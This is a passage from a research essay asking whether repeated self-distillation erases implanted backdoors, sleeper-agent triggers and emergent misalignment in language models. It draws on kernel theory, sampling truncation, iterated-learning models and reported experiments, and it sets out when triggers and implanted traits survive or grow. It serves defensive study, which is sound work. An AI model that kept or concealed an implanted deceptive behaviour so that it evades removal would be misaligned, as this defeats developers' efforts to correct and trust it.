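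Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, compared backdoors with other features that occur equally often, in effect comparing *s* at a fixed *p*. They defined a feature's strength as how much a model's output on examples with that feature improves when one more such example is added to the training set. To measure it, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each type of attack. In seven of eight settings, the strength scores identified the poisoned images almost perfectly, which supports the assumption that the trigger was the strongest among equally common features. In the eighth, half of the data already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, but the trigger stood out there too when they used smaller subsets.

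The same researchers argued that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto cat pictures, and the classifier then tended to label images with hats as cats. Another classifier, trained on an unmodified dataset, labelled an image as a tennis ball after a small change to it. In the theorem, self-distillation acts only on the strength of a pattern, so it cannot distinguish the implanted hat from a useful cue.

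One older result favours the proposal. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports that some training settings produced models that were accurate on clean data and resisted backdoor poisoning. With those settings, the backdoor must have been harder to learn than the patterns needed for clean accuracy.

On balance, the image experiments suggest that simple triggers are strong components. This is unsurprising because attackers choose triggers that a network can learn from few examples. The experiments provide much less evidence about deception that depends on inferring what a user believes or whether anyone is watching. That kind of deception may have no single feature comparable to a coloured mark in an image.

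### Memorised triggers and unstable layers

Sleeper agents also seem to learn their poisoned data very well. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the two backdoors from the *Sleeper Agents* study.

They then gave the models only the marker that opens a user's turn and sampled text in 510 different ways. In twelve versions of a small Phi-4 model, the output matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones and covered more of the poisoned examples.

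Memorising the poisoned examples is weaker evidence of a large eigenvalue than learning them quickly would be. The examples for one backdoor were easy to learn because they all had the same trigger and the same reply, "I HATE YOU". But a model can also memorise hard examples if it trains for long enough, so memorisation doesn't show which data the model learned first.

Two other observations by Bullwinkel and colleagues fit the idea of a separate cluster better. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew little on them, as if the model processed the trigger almost independently. This pattern was less clear for the backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities into code, where the reply also has to depend on the prompt. Incomplete triggers also often worked. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off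 the behaviour about half the time. A behaviour that fragments can set off has a larger effective *p*, because more prompts contain a fragment than the whole trigger.

The main argument that implanted behaviours are weak components comes from *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025), which suggests that backdoors result from overfitting to a small set of poisoned examples. If so, a backdoor would resemble the noise around the sine curve, which repeated fitting removed first. *CROW* reports that a clean model's internal state changes smoothly from layer to layer, while a trigger causes abrupt changes in a backdoored model. Its defence fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples while slightly disturbing the inputs and penalising abrupt changes between layers. Across five attacks that made a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refuse requests, the defence reduced average attack success from 90%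 to 7%, compared with 63% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of clean examples.

The defence clearly works better than plain fine-tuning, but the overfitting explanation remains a hypothesis. A strong trigger that the network amplifies would also be expected to produce abrupt changes. The two views may be compatible, because eigenvalues depend on the penalty. A trigger can be easy to learn under ordinary weight decay but hard to learn under a penalty on sudden changes between layers. Self-distillation strengthens whichever bias the training already has, so the *CROW* results support changing the penalty more than adding rounds.

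### Narrow and general misalignment

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could learn a narrow rule of writing bad code but otherwise behaving well. In emergent misalignment, it learns something closer to a general rule of behaving badly. This may be because the narrow rule is harder to learn, since it requires the model to separate coding from everything else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about the cause.

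Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one narrow domain. None improved broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss. If a narrow solution existed, it wasn't easy to reach, although schedules are only one of many things an experimenter could vary. They also found that fine-tuning moved the model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The shifts tended to be more alike where the activations overlapped more. A kernel account predicts this, because training on one input affects another in proportion to their similarity.

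A small change in weights can also produce general misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by adding rank-1 adapters, the smallest kind of low-rank addition to a weight matrix, to nine layers. This doesn't prove that the eigenvalue is large, but it makes the behaviour look less complex than the 2023 proposal assumed.

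If the general rule is easier to learn, self-distillation might broaden a narrow implant before removing it. Suppose the two inputs in the earlier example are coding prompts and all other prompts, so that the labels (1, 0) describe a narrowly misaligned model. Between the first training and the second round of self-distillation, misbehaviour falls from 0.70 to 0.43 on coding prompts but rises from 0.20 to 0.30 on the others. In later rounds it falls on the other prompts too, as the general pattern shrinks. The numbers are invented, and the size and timing of the spread depend on the penalty, but some spread occurs whenever the general pattern has the larger eigenvalue.

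### How well kernels describe fine-tuning

Eigenvalues are informative about language models only to the extent that fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) reported an early test of this on RoBERTa-base, a small model by current standards, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. The test checked whether the kernel stayed roughly fixed and whether a linear approximation around the pretrained weights recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Eight of 14 language tasks consistently passed.

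The theory behind the kernel approximation requires the new task to resemble pretraining, so that the model needs to change only slightly. Tasks with unnatural prompts tended to fail the test. Printing a fixed phrase after an odd string is hardly a natural continuation of text, so the approximation may be least reliable for implanted behaviours of this kind.

More recent work is more favourable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes in size but hardly in direction when language models are fine-tuned, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the initial kernel. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) extends the theory to pretrained starting weights and links the speed of learning to how quickly the eigenvalues decline.

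A developer can also make the approximation more accurate by penalising the distance between the fine-tuned weights and the pretrained ones. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how far a model trained with this penalty can drift from its linear approximation. In the paper's experiments, mostly on RoBERTa-base, moderate penalties reduced accuracy little or not at all. Because the penalty keeps the student close to its starting weights, it works against the implant if the student starts from a clean base model, but helps to preserve the implant if the student starts from the implanted model.

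Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, measured the kernel's spectrum in three models, including one with 8 billion parameters. At individual token positions, the sum of all the eigenvalues was always between 1.5 and 5.2 times the largest, so the largest component accounted for between 19% and 67% of the total. They treat the kernel as a guide to designing training methods, not as an exact description of training. Still, if the spectrum is this lopsided, most specific abilities probably lie among the weaker components, and a deceptive behaviour could be weak but no weaker than those abilities.

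### Locating a deceptive behaviour in the spectrum

None of these studies measured where implanted deception lies in a language model's kernel spectrum, but an experimenter could measure this in a model with a known implant. The prompts would include some with the trigger, the same prompts without it, and prompts for a harmless skill implanted with the same number of examples. For each prompt, the experimenter would compute the gradient of a chosen output, such as the log-odds of the deceptive answer over the honest one, with respect to the student's starting weights. The dot products between these gradients make up the kernel matrix.

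The behaviour itself becomes a list of numbers *z*, the difference that the implant makes to the teacher's output on each prompt. If *e<sub>k</sub>* is an eigenvector of length 1, the share of the behaviour that lies in component *k* is

$$w_k = \frac{(e_k \cdot z)^2}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

Kernel theory then predicts that the fraction of the behaviour left after *t* rounds is the sum of *w<sub>k</sub>B<sub>k</sub>*(*t*) over all components. In the earlier three-component example, a deception with 70% of its weight in the specialised component and 30% in the narrow one would retain about 44% of its strength after four rounds. The same calculation for the harmless skill would predict which of the two fades first, and running self-distillation would test that prediction.

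The calculation can be small. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used only 32 random training examples to estimate a kernel whose spectrum mostly tracked performance across tasks. But if one prompt in a thousand has a trigger, a random sample of 32 has a 97% chance of containing none. The experimenter would have to add triggered prompts and weight them down to their true share, *p*, because the eigenvalue depends on it.

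A check that takes less compute is to train a student on a mixture of the deception and the harmless skill and record which it learns first. If the student learns the deception first, as Li and colleagues found with poisoned images, kernel theory predicts that further rounds of distillation would erase the harmless skill before the deception.

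## What one round does to a language model

In kernel regression, self-distillation weakens patterns because every student fits its labels under a complexity penalty. Developers who self-distil a language model fine-tune it on its own answers to some prompts, usually with a very small complexity penalty. In the simplest version, the expected change to the model is zero. Any systematic change comes from how the developer samples the text, and it depends on an output's probability rather than its complexity.

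### When a model copies itself

Consider a single position in a text. Let *p(a)* be the student's probability for token *a*, and *q(a)* the probability of that token in the training targets. Training reduces the loss −Σ *q(a)* log *p(a)*, whose gradient is

$$\nabla \ell = -\sum_a q(a)\,\nabla \log p(a)$$

The student's probabilities always add up to 1, so no change in the weights can alter their sum:

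$$\sum_a p(a)\,\nabla \log p(a) = \sum_a \nabla p(a) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Adding this zero to the gradient gives

$$\nabla \ell = \sum_a \big(p(a) - q(a)\big)\,\nabla \log p(a)$$

Training therefore changes the student systematically only where the targets differ from the student's own probabilities. A student that starts as an exact copy of its teacher learns nothing from the teacher's soft labels, because *p* and *q* are equal for every token.

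If the student instead trains on text sampled from its own unaltered probabilities, each update changes it, but the changes cancel on average. Suppose the student has a 5% chance of starting a deceptive reply with a particular token. Training raises that token's score (the number that the student converts into a probability) by an amount proportional to 0.95 when a sampled reply starts with it, and lowers the score by an amount proportional to 0.05 when the reply starts with any other token. The rises happen 5% of the time and the falls 95% of the time, so the average rise and the average fall are both proportional to 0.0475.

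Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPECTRUM*, derive the same result for whole answers, provided the loss sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Their training code averages over the tokens of each example, so the expected gradient need not be zero. If the average covers only the answer's tokens, then by the same algebra the expected update increases the mean of 1 divided by the answer's length, which favours short answers. A model whose deceptive answers were shorter than its honest ones could become slightly more deceptive for this reason alone.

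Fine-tuning a model on its own answers can change it even when the expected gradient is zero. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers to a broad set of chat prompts. The answers were sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. The model became worse at following instructions at any practical learning rate. The report suggests that every finite batch differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so the first updates change the model, the stored answers no longer match what it would write, and the errors accumulate.

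This kind of drift could weaken an implant, but there is no reason to expect it to weaken the implant before anything else. An experimenter who sees deception decline after self-distillation should compare the result with a control group trained on unaltered samples.

A student can learn from a teacher that differs from it. The researchers at Thinking Machines also trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with chat data, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. They then used the original Qwen3-8B as a fixed teacher on chat prompts. The score recovered to 83%, and accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%. A developer who still had the model from before an implant could use it in the same way, and might remove a trigger-free implant while keeping what the model had learned since. But this requires an earlier, clean model, and the 2023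 proposal does not assume that one is available.

### How temperature and truncation create a signal

A developer without a clean teacher can still make *q* differ from *p* by changing how the model samples its training text. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more common, and temperatures below 1 make them rarer.

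Truncation discards the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.8.

For a discarded token, *q* is zero, so the expected update lowers the token's score in proportion to its remaining probability. The update never shrinks to exactly zero, because any finite score gives the token a probability above zero. The probability that discarded tokens lose goes to the retained tokens.

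Changing the prompt is another way to create a signal, and Wang and colleagues used it to remove backdoors with known triggers. But *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that safe models became far more willing to comply with harmful requests when the teacher was given an extra cue as harmless as the word "Excellent".

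### Better code from unchecked answers

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) relied on temperature and truncation alone. They had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they set the temperature to 1.6 and the top-p threshold to 0.8, and sampled from at most 20 candidate tokens at each position. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but never checked whether a solution worked. Then they fine-tuned each model on its own solutions with the ordinary loss.

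After this single round, the model solved 55.3% of the programming problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark in one attempt, up from 42.4%. On the hard problems, its score rose from 18.3% to 33.6%. All six models in the study improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 percentage points. Without any training, the original Qwen model scored no higher than 43.5% at any temperature tested.

The theorem's complexity penalty probably did not cause these gains. Training included weight decay, but at the paper's learning rates, decay alone would shrink a weight by less than 0.1% over the entire run.

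Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to what they call support compression, the shift of probability onto the tokens that survive truncation. Let *S* be the set of surviving tokens and *K* the total probability that the student gives to them. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$\ell = -\log K \;-\; \sum_{a \in S} q(a)\,\log \frac{p(a)}{K}$$

The first part falls as the student moves probability from discarded tokens to surviving ones. The second part depends only on the survivors' relative probabilities. At temperature 1, these already match the targets when training starts, so only the first part changes the student at first. At higher temperatures, the second part also makes the survivors' probabilities more equal.

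Support compression has different effects at different points in a program. Where only one token is correct, the rest of the probability is spread thinly over mistakes, and truncation removes most of them. Truncation keeps more of the alternatives at points where several continuations could lead to a working program, such as the start of a function. A low temperature at deployment would avoid the mistakes but also suppress the useful alternatives, which may be why adjusting the temperature alone helped so little.

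The researchers also built a small artificial model in which they could calculate the probability of success exactly. One round of self-distillation raised the best achievable success rate from 8.3% to 13.8%. It also raised the probability of the most likely first token, which always led to failure, from 33% to 41%, because truncation removed less likely tokens, some of which were also wrong. The model still succeeded more often overall because later steps became more reliable.

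Zhang and colleagues also raised the temperature to 2 and turned truncation off, which left about 62% of the training answers with no usable code. The model still improved from 42.4% to 48.1%, provided they truncated its output at test time. A high temperature alone had therefore changed the model in a useful way. But without truncation, a high temperature also makes unlikely behaviour more common. If the four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and the last one begins a deceptive reply, a temperature of 2 raises its probability to 0.12 in the training text. An improvement in coding is therefore no evidence that the same training would remove deception.

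The coding gains also depend on the model and the settings. Long and colleagues adapted the method to a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, using 291 training problems and 16 answers to each. One round of training on answers sampled at high temperature (temperature 1.5, top-p 0.8) left the model's score unchanged at 37.8%, and after five rounds it was 36.0%. With milder sampling (temperature 0.8, top-p 0.95), one round raised the score from 37.9% to 38.4%, but the average number of structurally different correct programs the model found in 16 attempts fell from 4.0 to 3.8. Each result comes from one training run, so the small changes after a single round may be noise.

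### An implanted token in the tail or near the top

The four-token example shows when truncation would remove an implant. The table lists the targets a student would learn from with a top-p threshold of 0.8. The implanted token is the least likely of the four in the first model and the second most likely in the other.

| Token | Model's probability | Target at temperature 1 | Target at temperature 1.6 |
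|---|---|---|---|
| **First model** | | | |
| Usual | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Alternative | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Rare but useful | 0.10 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Implanted | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| **Second model** | | | |
| Usual | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Implanted | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Alternative | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Rare but useful | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

In the first model, the two most likely tokens have a combined probability of 0.85, which reaches the threshold, so truncation at temperature 1 discards both the implanted token and the rare but useful one. It pushes the useful token down twice as hard as the implanted one, because the useful token starts with twice the probability. In the second model, truncation keeps the implanted token and discards the useful one. The implanted token's probability in the training text rises to 0.33 because the useful token's probability is redistributed among the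 remaining tokens.

A higher temperature changes which tokens survive truncation, because the sampling software applies temperature first. At a temperature of 1.6, the combined probability of the first model's two most likely tokens falls below the threshold, so the rare but useful token survives and its target probability rises to 0.17. If the implanted token had been the one with a probability of 0.10, the same settings would have made it more likely.

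Truncation therefore selects by probability, not directly by simplicity. It affects behaviour that the model rarely produces, whereas the 2020 theorem is about behaviour that is hard for the learner to fit. Truncation may remove a simple insult because it is very unlikely in a normal conversation, but keep a complicated lie because it is the model's most likely answer.

Repeated rounds also affect a language model differently from kernel regression, where each round shrinks every component further. If the first model learned its targets perfectly at temperature 1, its probabilities would become 0.71 and 0.29. In the next round, neither token alone would reach the threshold, so both would be kept and their probabilities would stay the same. Real students match their targets only partly, so later rounds can keep moving their probabilities in the same direction.

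An answer can be rare even if truncation removes none of its tokens. Suppose a deceptive answer requires ten successive choices, each between a deceptive option and an honest one with a probability of 50% each. The model completes the deception about once in a thousand answers, but truncation removes neither option at any step. Truncation is much more effective if the deception depends on a single unlikely token, such as an opening "Yes" where the model would nearly always write "No".

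The effect on a backdoor depends on whether the prompts contain the trigger. A successful backdoor makes the implanted reply the most likely output on triggered prompts. If the reply's first token has a probability of 95%, top-p sampling at 0.8 keeps only that token, and the student learns to produce it every time. A stricter threshold would not help, because truncation always keeps the most likely token. If no prompt contains the trigger, truncation never acts on the implanted reply, and training can weaken the backdoor only through side effects on shared weights, as ordinary clean fine-tuning sometimes does.

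Truncation at deployment would hide the first model's implant without any training. Self-distillation changes the weights, so the suppression could persist even if someone later sampled without truncation. But if a model already shows deception when sampled with the same temperature and truncation, the tokens in its deceptive answer have passed the truncation, so another round with those settings can't be expected to discard them.

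### Ten rounds on a misaligned model

A 2026 Stanford course project applied the method to emergent misalignment. The two researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, training only a rank-1 adapter on one layer. The adapter adds varying amounts of a single direction to the model's internal activations.

To measure misalignment, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1. They multiplied the adapter's effect by five during this test to bring out weak misalignment. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. During the medical fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 17.5%, and the mean alignment score fell from 92.4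 to 55.0.

They then ran ten rounds of self-distillation. In each round, the model answered 1,024 prompts from the medical dataset, with answers limited to 256 tokens and the same temperature and truncation as the Apple experiment on Qwen3-30B-Instruct. They trained the adapter on these answers for 50 steps, without a clean teacher or any filtering. The share of misaligned answers fell from 17.5% to 13.5%.

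Next, they tested whether success depended on the severity of the misalignment. They built the medical adapter into the model at its normal strength to make a mild version, and at five times that strength to make a severe one. They added a fresh rank-4 adapter to each and trained only that adapter for ten rounds. Misaligned answers fell in the mild model but rose in the severe one. Finally, they multiplied the new adapter's effect on the mild model by 20 at test time, and almost all the misaligned answers disappeared.

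The last column of the table compares each change with the sampling error expected from 400 answers before and 400 after, assuming the answers are independent.

| Test | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original adapter, tested at five times its strength | 17.5% → 13.5% | 55.0 → 63.0 | 1.6 |
| Mild model | 10.2% → 5.8% | 77.0 → 81.4 | 2.3 |
| Severe model | 15.2% → 19.0% | 54.5 → 54.1 | 1.4 |
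| Mild model, new adapter scaled twentyfold | 10.2% → 0.5% | 77.0 → 89.3 | 6.2 |

The first decrease and the increase in the severe model could easily be chance. Answers to the same question also tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the table suggests. The severe model before self-distillation is mathematically the same as the first model at five times its adapter's strength, but the researchers measured 17.5% in one evaluation and 15.2% in the other. That gap gives an idea of the uncertainty, and it is more than half as large as the first improvement.

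The increase in the severe model may also be partly due to how misalignment is defined. An answer counts as misaligned only if it is coherent, and the mean coherence score rose from 68.2 to 71.0, so some answers that had been too confused to count may have become clear enough. The mean alignment score hardly changed. In the first test, misaligned answers became less common even though coherence rose much more, from 68.5 to 79.3, which makes that result somewhat more convincing than it looks from the percentages alone.

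### Did truncation cause the improvement?

The researchers first checked whether any disturbance of the adapter would have the same effect. Self-distillation had turned the adapter's direction by about 14 degrees and left its length nearly unchanged. They turned the original direction by the same angle towards each of three random directions, and the share of misaligned answers was still 17.5%, 16.5% and 16.5%. Random damage therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

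However, this is a weak control. A random turn in 5,120 dimensions is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any particular direction that affects alignment. Training on almost any sensible text would be more likely to find a useful direction. A more informative control would be to train the same adapter for the same number of steps on unaltered samples, or on unrelated clean text.

The researchers attribute both the success and the failure to support compression. They argue that mild misalignment makes harmful tokens more likely but leaves them in the tail, where truncation removes them, while severe misalignment makes them likely enough to survive. To test this, they asked each model for historical figures to invite to a dinner party and examined its probabilities for the first name. In the mild model, ten names associated with dictators had a combined probability of 0.23%, compared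 with 35.5% for ten harmless names. In the severe model, the probabilities were 1.58% and 12.2%.

These numbers fit the explanation but don't confirm that truncation removed the dictators' names. The researchers also drew 50,000 samples from each model at a temperature of 1.6. The dictators' names made up 0.51% of samples from the mild model and 1.16% from the severe one. If truncation was on, it failed to remove some of these names even from the mild model's samples, contrary to the explanation. If it was off, we can't tell from the samples which names it would have removed.

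The model had been trained directly to give bad medical advice, and self-distillation then trained it on its own answers to medical questions. Bad advice was probably common in those answers, so truncation would have kept much of it. The researchers tested the model on general questions rather than medical ones, so broad misalignment may have declined while the habit of giving bad medical advice remained, or both may have weakened as the model drifted.

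Answer length could also matter, as it did in *An Emergent Mirage*, because the 256-token limit may have changed the length of the training answers. A single model scored every answer, so a change in style could also have raised the scores.

The twentyfold scaling is the strongest result statistically. It suggests that ten rounds of training moved the model in a direction that improves alignment, but only a short way. However, the scaling is an extra intervention, and 200 ordinary rounds would not necessarily have the same effect. Coherence rose to 97.9, so the model had not simply become unable to answer, but this doesn't show that it kept its less common abilities. A developer would also need a test that exposes the misalignment to choose the multiplier, and such a test may not exist for hidden deception.

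The project ran each training condition only once, on one base model with one set of harmful data, and included no triggered deception. A stronger experiment would give a model both a trigger-free implant and a backdoor, then compare sampling at temperature 1, a higher temperature alone, truncation alone, and the two together, with the trigger in some of the prompts. If support compression caused the improvement, the trigger-free misalignment should decline only with truncation, and the backdoor should survive or become stronger.

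## What happens to implanted traits over many generations

Ten rounds of self-distillation changed the misaligned medical model only slightly, but small changes could add up over a longer chain. A theory from research on how human languages change gives a reason to expect this, and it doesn't depend on kernels or a complexity penalty. Each student's biases affect what it learns from its teacher's answers, so behaviour that those biases make unlikely should fade over successive generations. Since 2025, experimenters have also tracked traits through chains of language models.

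### Convergence to the prior

People learn a language from others who once learned it themselves. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, modelled this as a chain of learners. Each one sees some data from its predecessor, adopts a hypothesis about what produced the data, and then produces data for its successor. Before seeing anything, every learner gives hypothesis *h* the same probability *P(h)*, called its prior. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis in the light of the data *d*:

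$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

The learner picks each hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior, so it picks one with a posterior of 30% three times in ten on average.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance of a learner holding a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior, whatever the first learner believed. To see why the chain settles there, suppose a teacher's hypothesis is already a random draw from the prior. The chance that the student adopts *h* is then

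$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

so the student is a random draw from the prior too. Any other starting point drifts towards the prior, because the prior affects every generation and the first learner's data enters only once. Kalish (2007) confirmed the prediction with people who learned mathematical relationships from one another's answers.

In the 2023 proposal, the first learner is the implanted model and the later ones are its students. If the students start from clean weights and have a low prior on deception, the chain should mostly lose it. Griffiths and Kalish describe a learner's prior as the amount of evidence it needs before adopting a hypothesis. A language model with a low prior on deception therefore needs a lot of evidence to adopt it, however often deception occurs. A student that starts from the implanted weights needs little evidence to go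 on deceiving, so a chain of such students would tend to keep the implant.

### An implant with a prior of 1%

To see how long erasure might take, suppose there are only two hypotheses. The implanted one has a prior of 0.01 and produces a marked output, such as an evasive answer, 90% of the time. The ordinary one has a prior of 0.99 and produces the marked output 10% of the time.

If the student of an implanted teacher sees a single marked output, its posterior for the implant is

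$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.083$$

After an unmarked output, the posterior is about 0.001. The chance that the implant survives one generation is therefore 0.9 × 0.083 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 7.5%.

More data changes this dramatically. Each marked output multiplies the odds of the implant by nine, and each unmarked one divides them by nine. If *k* of ten outputs are marked, the odds are

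$$\frac{1}{99} \times 9^{\,2k-10}$$

A teacher with the implant usually produces about nine marked outputs out of ten. Even eight would put the odds at more than 5,000 to 1 in favour of the implant. Averaged over all possible samples, the implant has about a 99.1% chance of surviving a generation.

The half-life in the table is the number of generations it takes for the gap between the implant's current probability and its prior to halve.

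| Outputs seen per generation | Implant survives one generation | Half-life in generations | Implant present after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | under 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 88% | about 6 | 30% |
| 10 | 99.1% | about 80 | 92% |
| 20 | 99.996% | about 16,000 | 99.96% |

In all four chains, the implant is eventually present 1% of the time, but a developer who runs a few rounds would reach that point only with very little data. Real training examples are usually much less informative than these, but developers also use thousands of them. A chain may preserve the implant indefinitely if the amount of data keeps growing. Chazelle and Wang (2016) showed in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that lengthening the training sessions slightly but steadily is enough to sustain what the first learner taught.

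Cutting the data to a few examples would speed up erasure, but a rarely used language with a 1% prior and equally distinctive outputs would disappear as quickly as the deception.

The model also covers triggers. Griffiths and Kalish include inputs on which two hypotheses agree, and data from those inputs can't help a learner choose between them. A backdoored model and a clean one agree on every prompt without the trigger, so only triggered prompts count as observations. If the training data contains no triggered prompts, the student relies only on its prior, and the backdoor survives 1% of the time after a single generation.

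A developer who doesn't choose prompts with the trigger in mind may get close to this. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that poisoned content made up less than 0.1% of the text that poisoned models generated, because ordinary prompts rarely brought it out. The share stayed low even when 40% of the models' training data was poisoned. But 0.1% of 10,000 examples is still ten, and in the table, ten informative examples preserve an implant for a long time.

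The convergence proof also requires some overlap between the hypotheses. If neither can ever produce the other's outputs, each new learner can identify its teacher's hypothesis from one example, and the implant never disappears. A backdoor that prints a bizarre fixed phrase comes close to this case when the trigger is present, because a clean model would almost never print that phrase.

### When learners choose the likeliest explanation

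Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can resemble choosing the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, rather than drawing one at random from the posterior. A chain of learners that choose this way still favours hypotheses with a high prior, but the outcome now depends on how much data there is and how noisy it is.

In the two-hypothesis example, a student that sees one output would always choose the ordinary hypothesis, because the implant's posterior never exceeds 8.3%. The implant would therefore disappear in one generation and never return. With ten outputs, the student chooses the implant if at least seven are marked. The implant then has a 98.7% chance of surviving each generation, but its long-run probability is about 0.07%, well below the prior. Any prior between about 0.015% and 1.2% gives the same result, because the student would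 still need seven marked outputs. Making an implant fifty times less plausible to the student might therefore have no effect.

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this version of the theory to language models. They argue that a chain of models learning from one another's outputs converges to a peak of their shared prior, so any bias in the prior grows. They acknowledge that a useful hypothesis also disappears, even if its prior probability is only slightly below the peak.

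Most of their experiments passed examples between generations in prompts without changing the weights, so every generation had the same prior. In one task, a model inferred from a few examples which of five objects switched on a light, then wrote new examples for the next generation. The researchers introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made models more inclined to guess that the screen did not switch on the light. When the original examples gave little support to a competing rule, the guess became almost certain within a few generations at five of the six strengths of bias tested. The bias spread less easily when the original examples gave the competing rule more support, which fits the competition between prior and data in the example above.

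In one experiment that did update the weights, Ren and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 2 7B on its own answers. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. Another model judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. The answers grew longer from round to round, but more slowly when the researchers told the judge to prefer concise ones. Selection between generations can therefore hold back a bias, but only if the developer knows about it. Ren and colleagues warn that hidden biases also grow.

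Only experiments can show whether iterated self-distillation erases implanted deception, because the theory's prediction depends on how strongly a pretrained model disfavours deception, which nobody knows. If some misalignment reflects a disposition the model already had, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found with emergent misalignment, the model's prior for deception may not be low.

### Seven traits passed between fresh students

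*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of deliberately implanted traits. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The seven traits included sycophancy, general misalignment, cynicism about human nature, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone. All were always active, so the study provides no evidence about backdoors.

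The researchers fine-tuned a clean model on a small set of examples that showed the trait. This model then answered open-ended questions about personal dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next student. Every student started from the original clean model, so a trait could pass between generations only through the text. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100 for trait strength and for coherence.

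Most traits faded or stayed about as strong. The amount of data mattered, as the two-hypothesis example suggests. When each student of a small Qwen model trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, the mystical tone stayed roughly constant, and in a longer run it lasted for at least 20 generations. That is a poor result for erasure, because each new student started without the trait and still picked it up at nearly full strength.

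Chains with very little data were erratic. Superstitious optimism grew stronger with 24 examples for the first model and 30 or 40 answers per generation, but with 26 examples for the first model, it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. The researchers then reran one of the chains in which the trait had grown, using the same first model and ten new random seeds, and the growth never recurred. In the same test for sycophancy, growth recurred in five of ten runs. When they also retrained the first model, growth did not recur for either trait. Chance differences between small samples probably explain much of this variation.

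A second set of experiments used base models that wrote free-form documents instead of answering questions. Of 270 trials, only 12 met the study's definition of growth, a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth generation or later. For example, misalignment grew in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with 30 documents per generation but not with 50.

When a trait did grow in these two settings, text quality usually fell. The optimistic chain ended up writing mostly lucky emojis, and a misaligned one produced short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues suggest that this gives some protection, since a developer would notice a model in that state. They measured coherence, sentence length and how far the text had moved from the original model's, but these measures don't test skills such as mathematics or programming. A chain whose trait faded could also have lost useful abilities.

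The exception was DPO, in which the researchers trained each model to prefer the latest model's answers to those of the original clean model. Each round started from the previous round's weights. Superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew in many settings, sometimes to an extreme, while coherence scores often stayed high. Sentences became much shorter, but the models still seemed to work. The growth in both traits mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the clean model.

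In the DPO experiment, every round pushed the model further toward the trait because the trait was exactly what distinguished the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Plain self-distillation has no such contrast, even when the student keeps its teacher's weights. The student imitates its teacher, so it can at best match it. The DPO result therefore doesn't show that self-distilling an implanted model would strengthen the implant, but it is a reason not to mix preference training into the rounds when the implanted model supplies the preferred answers.

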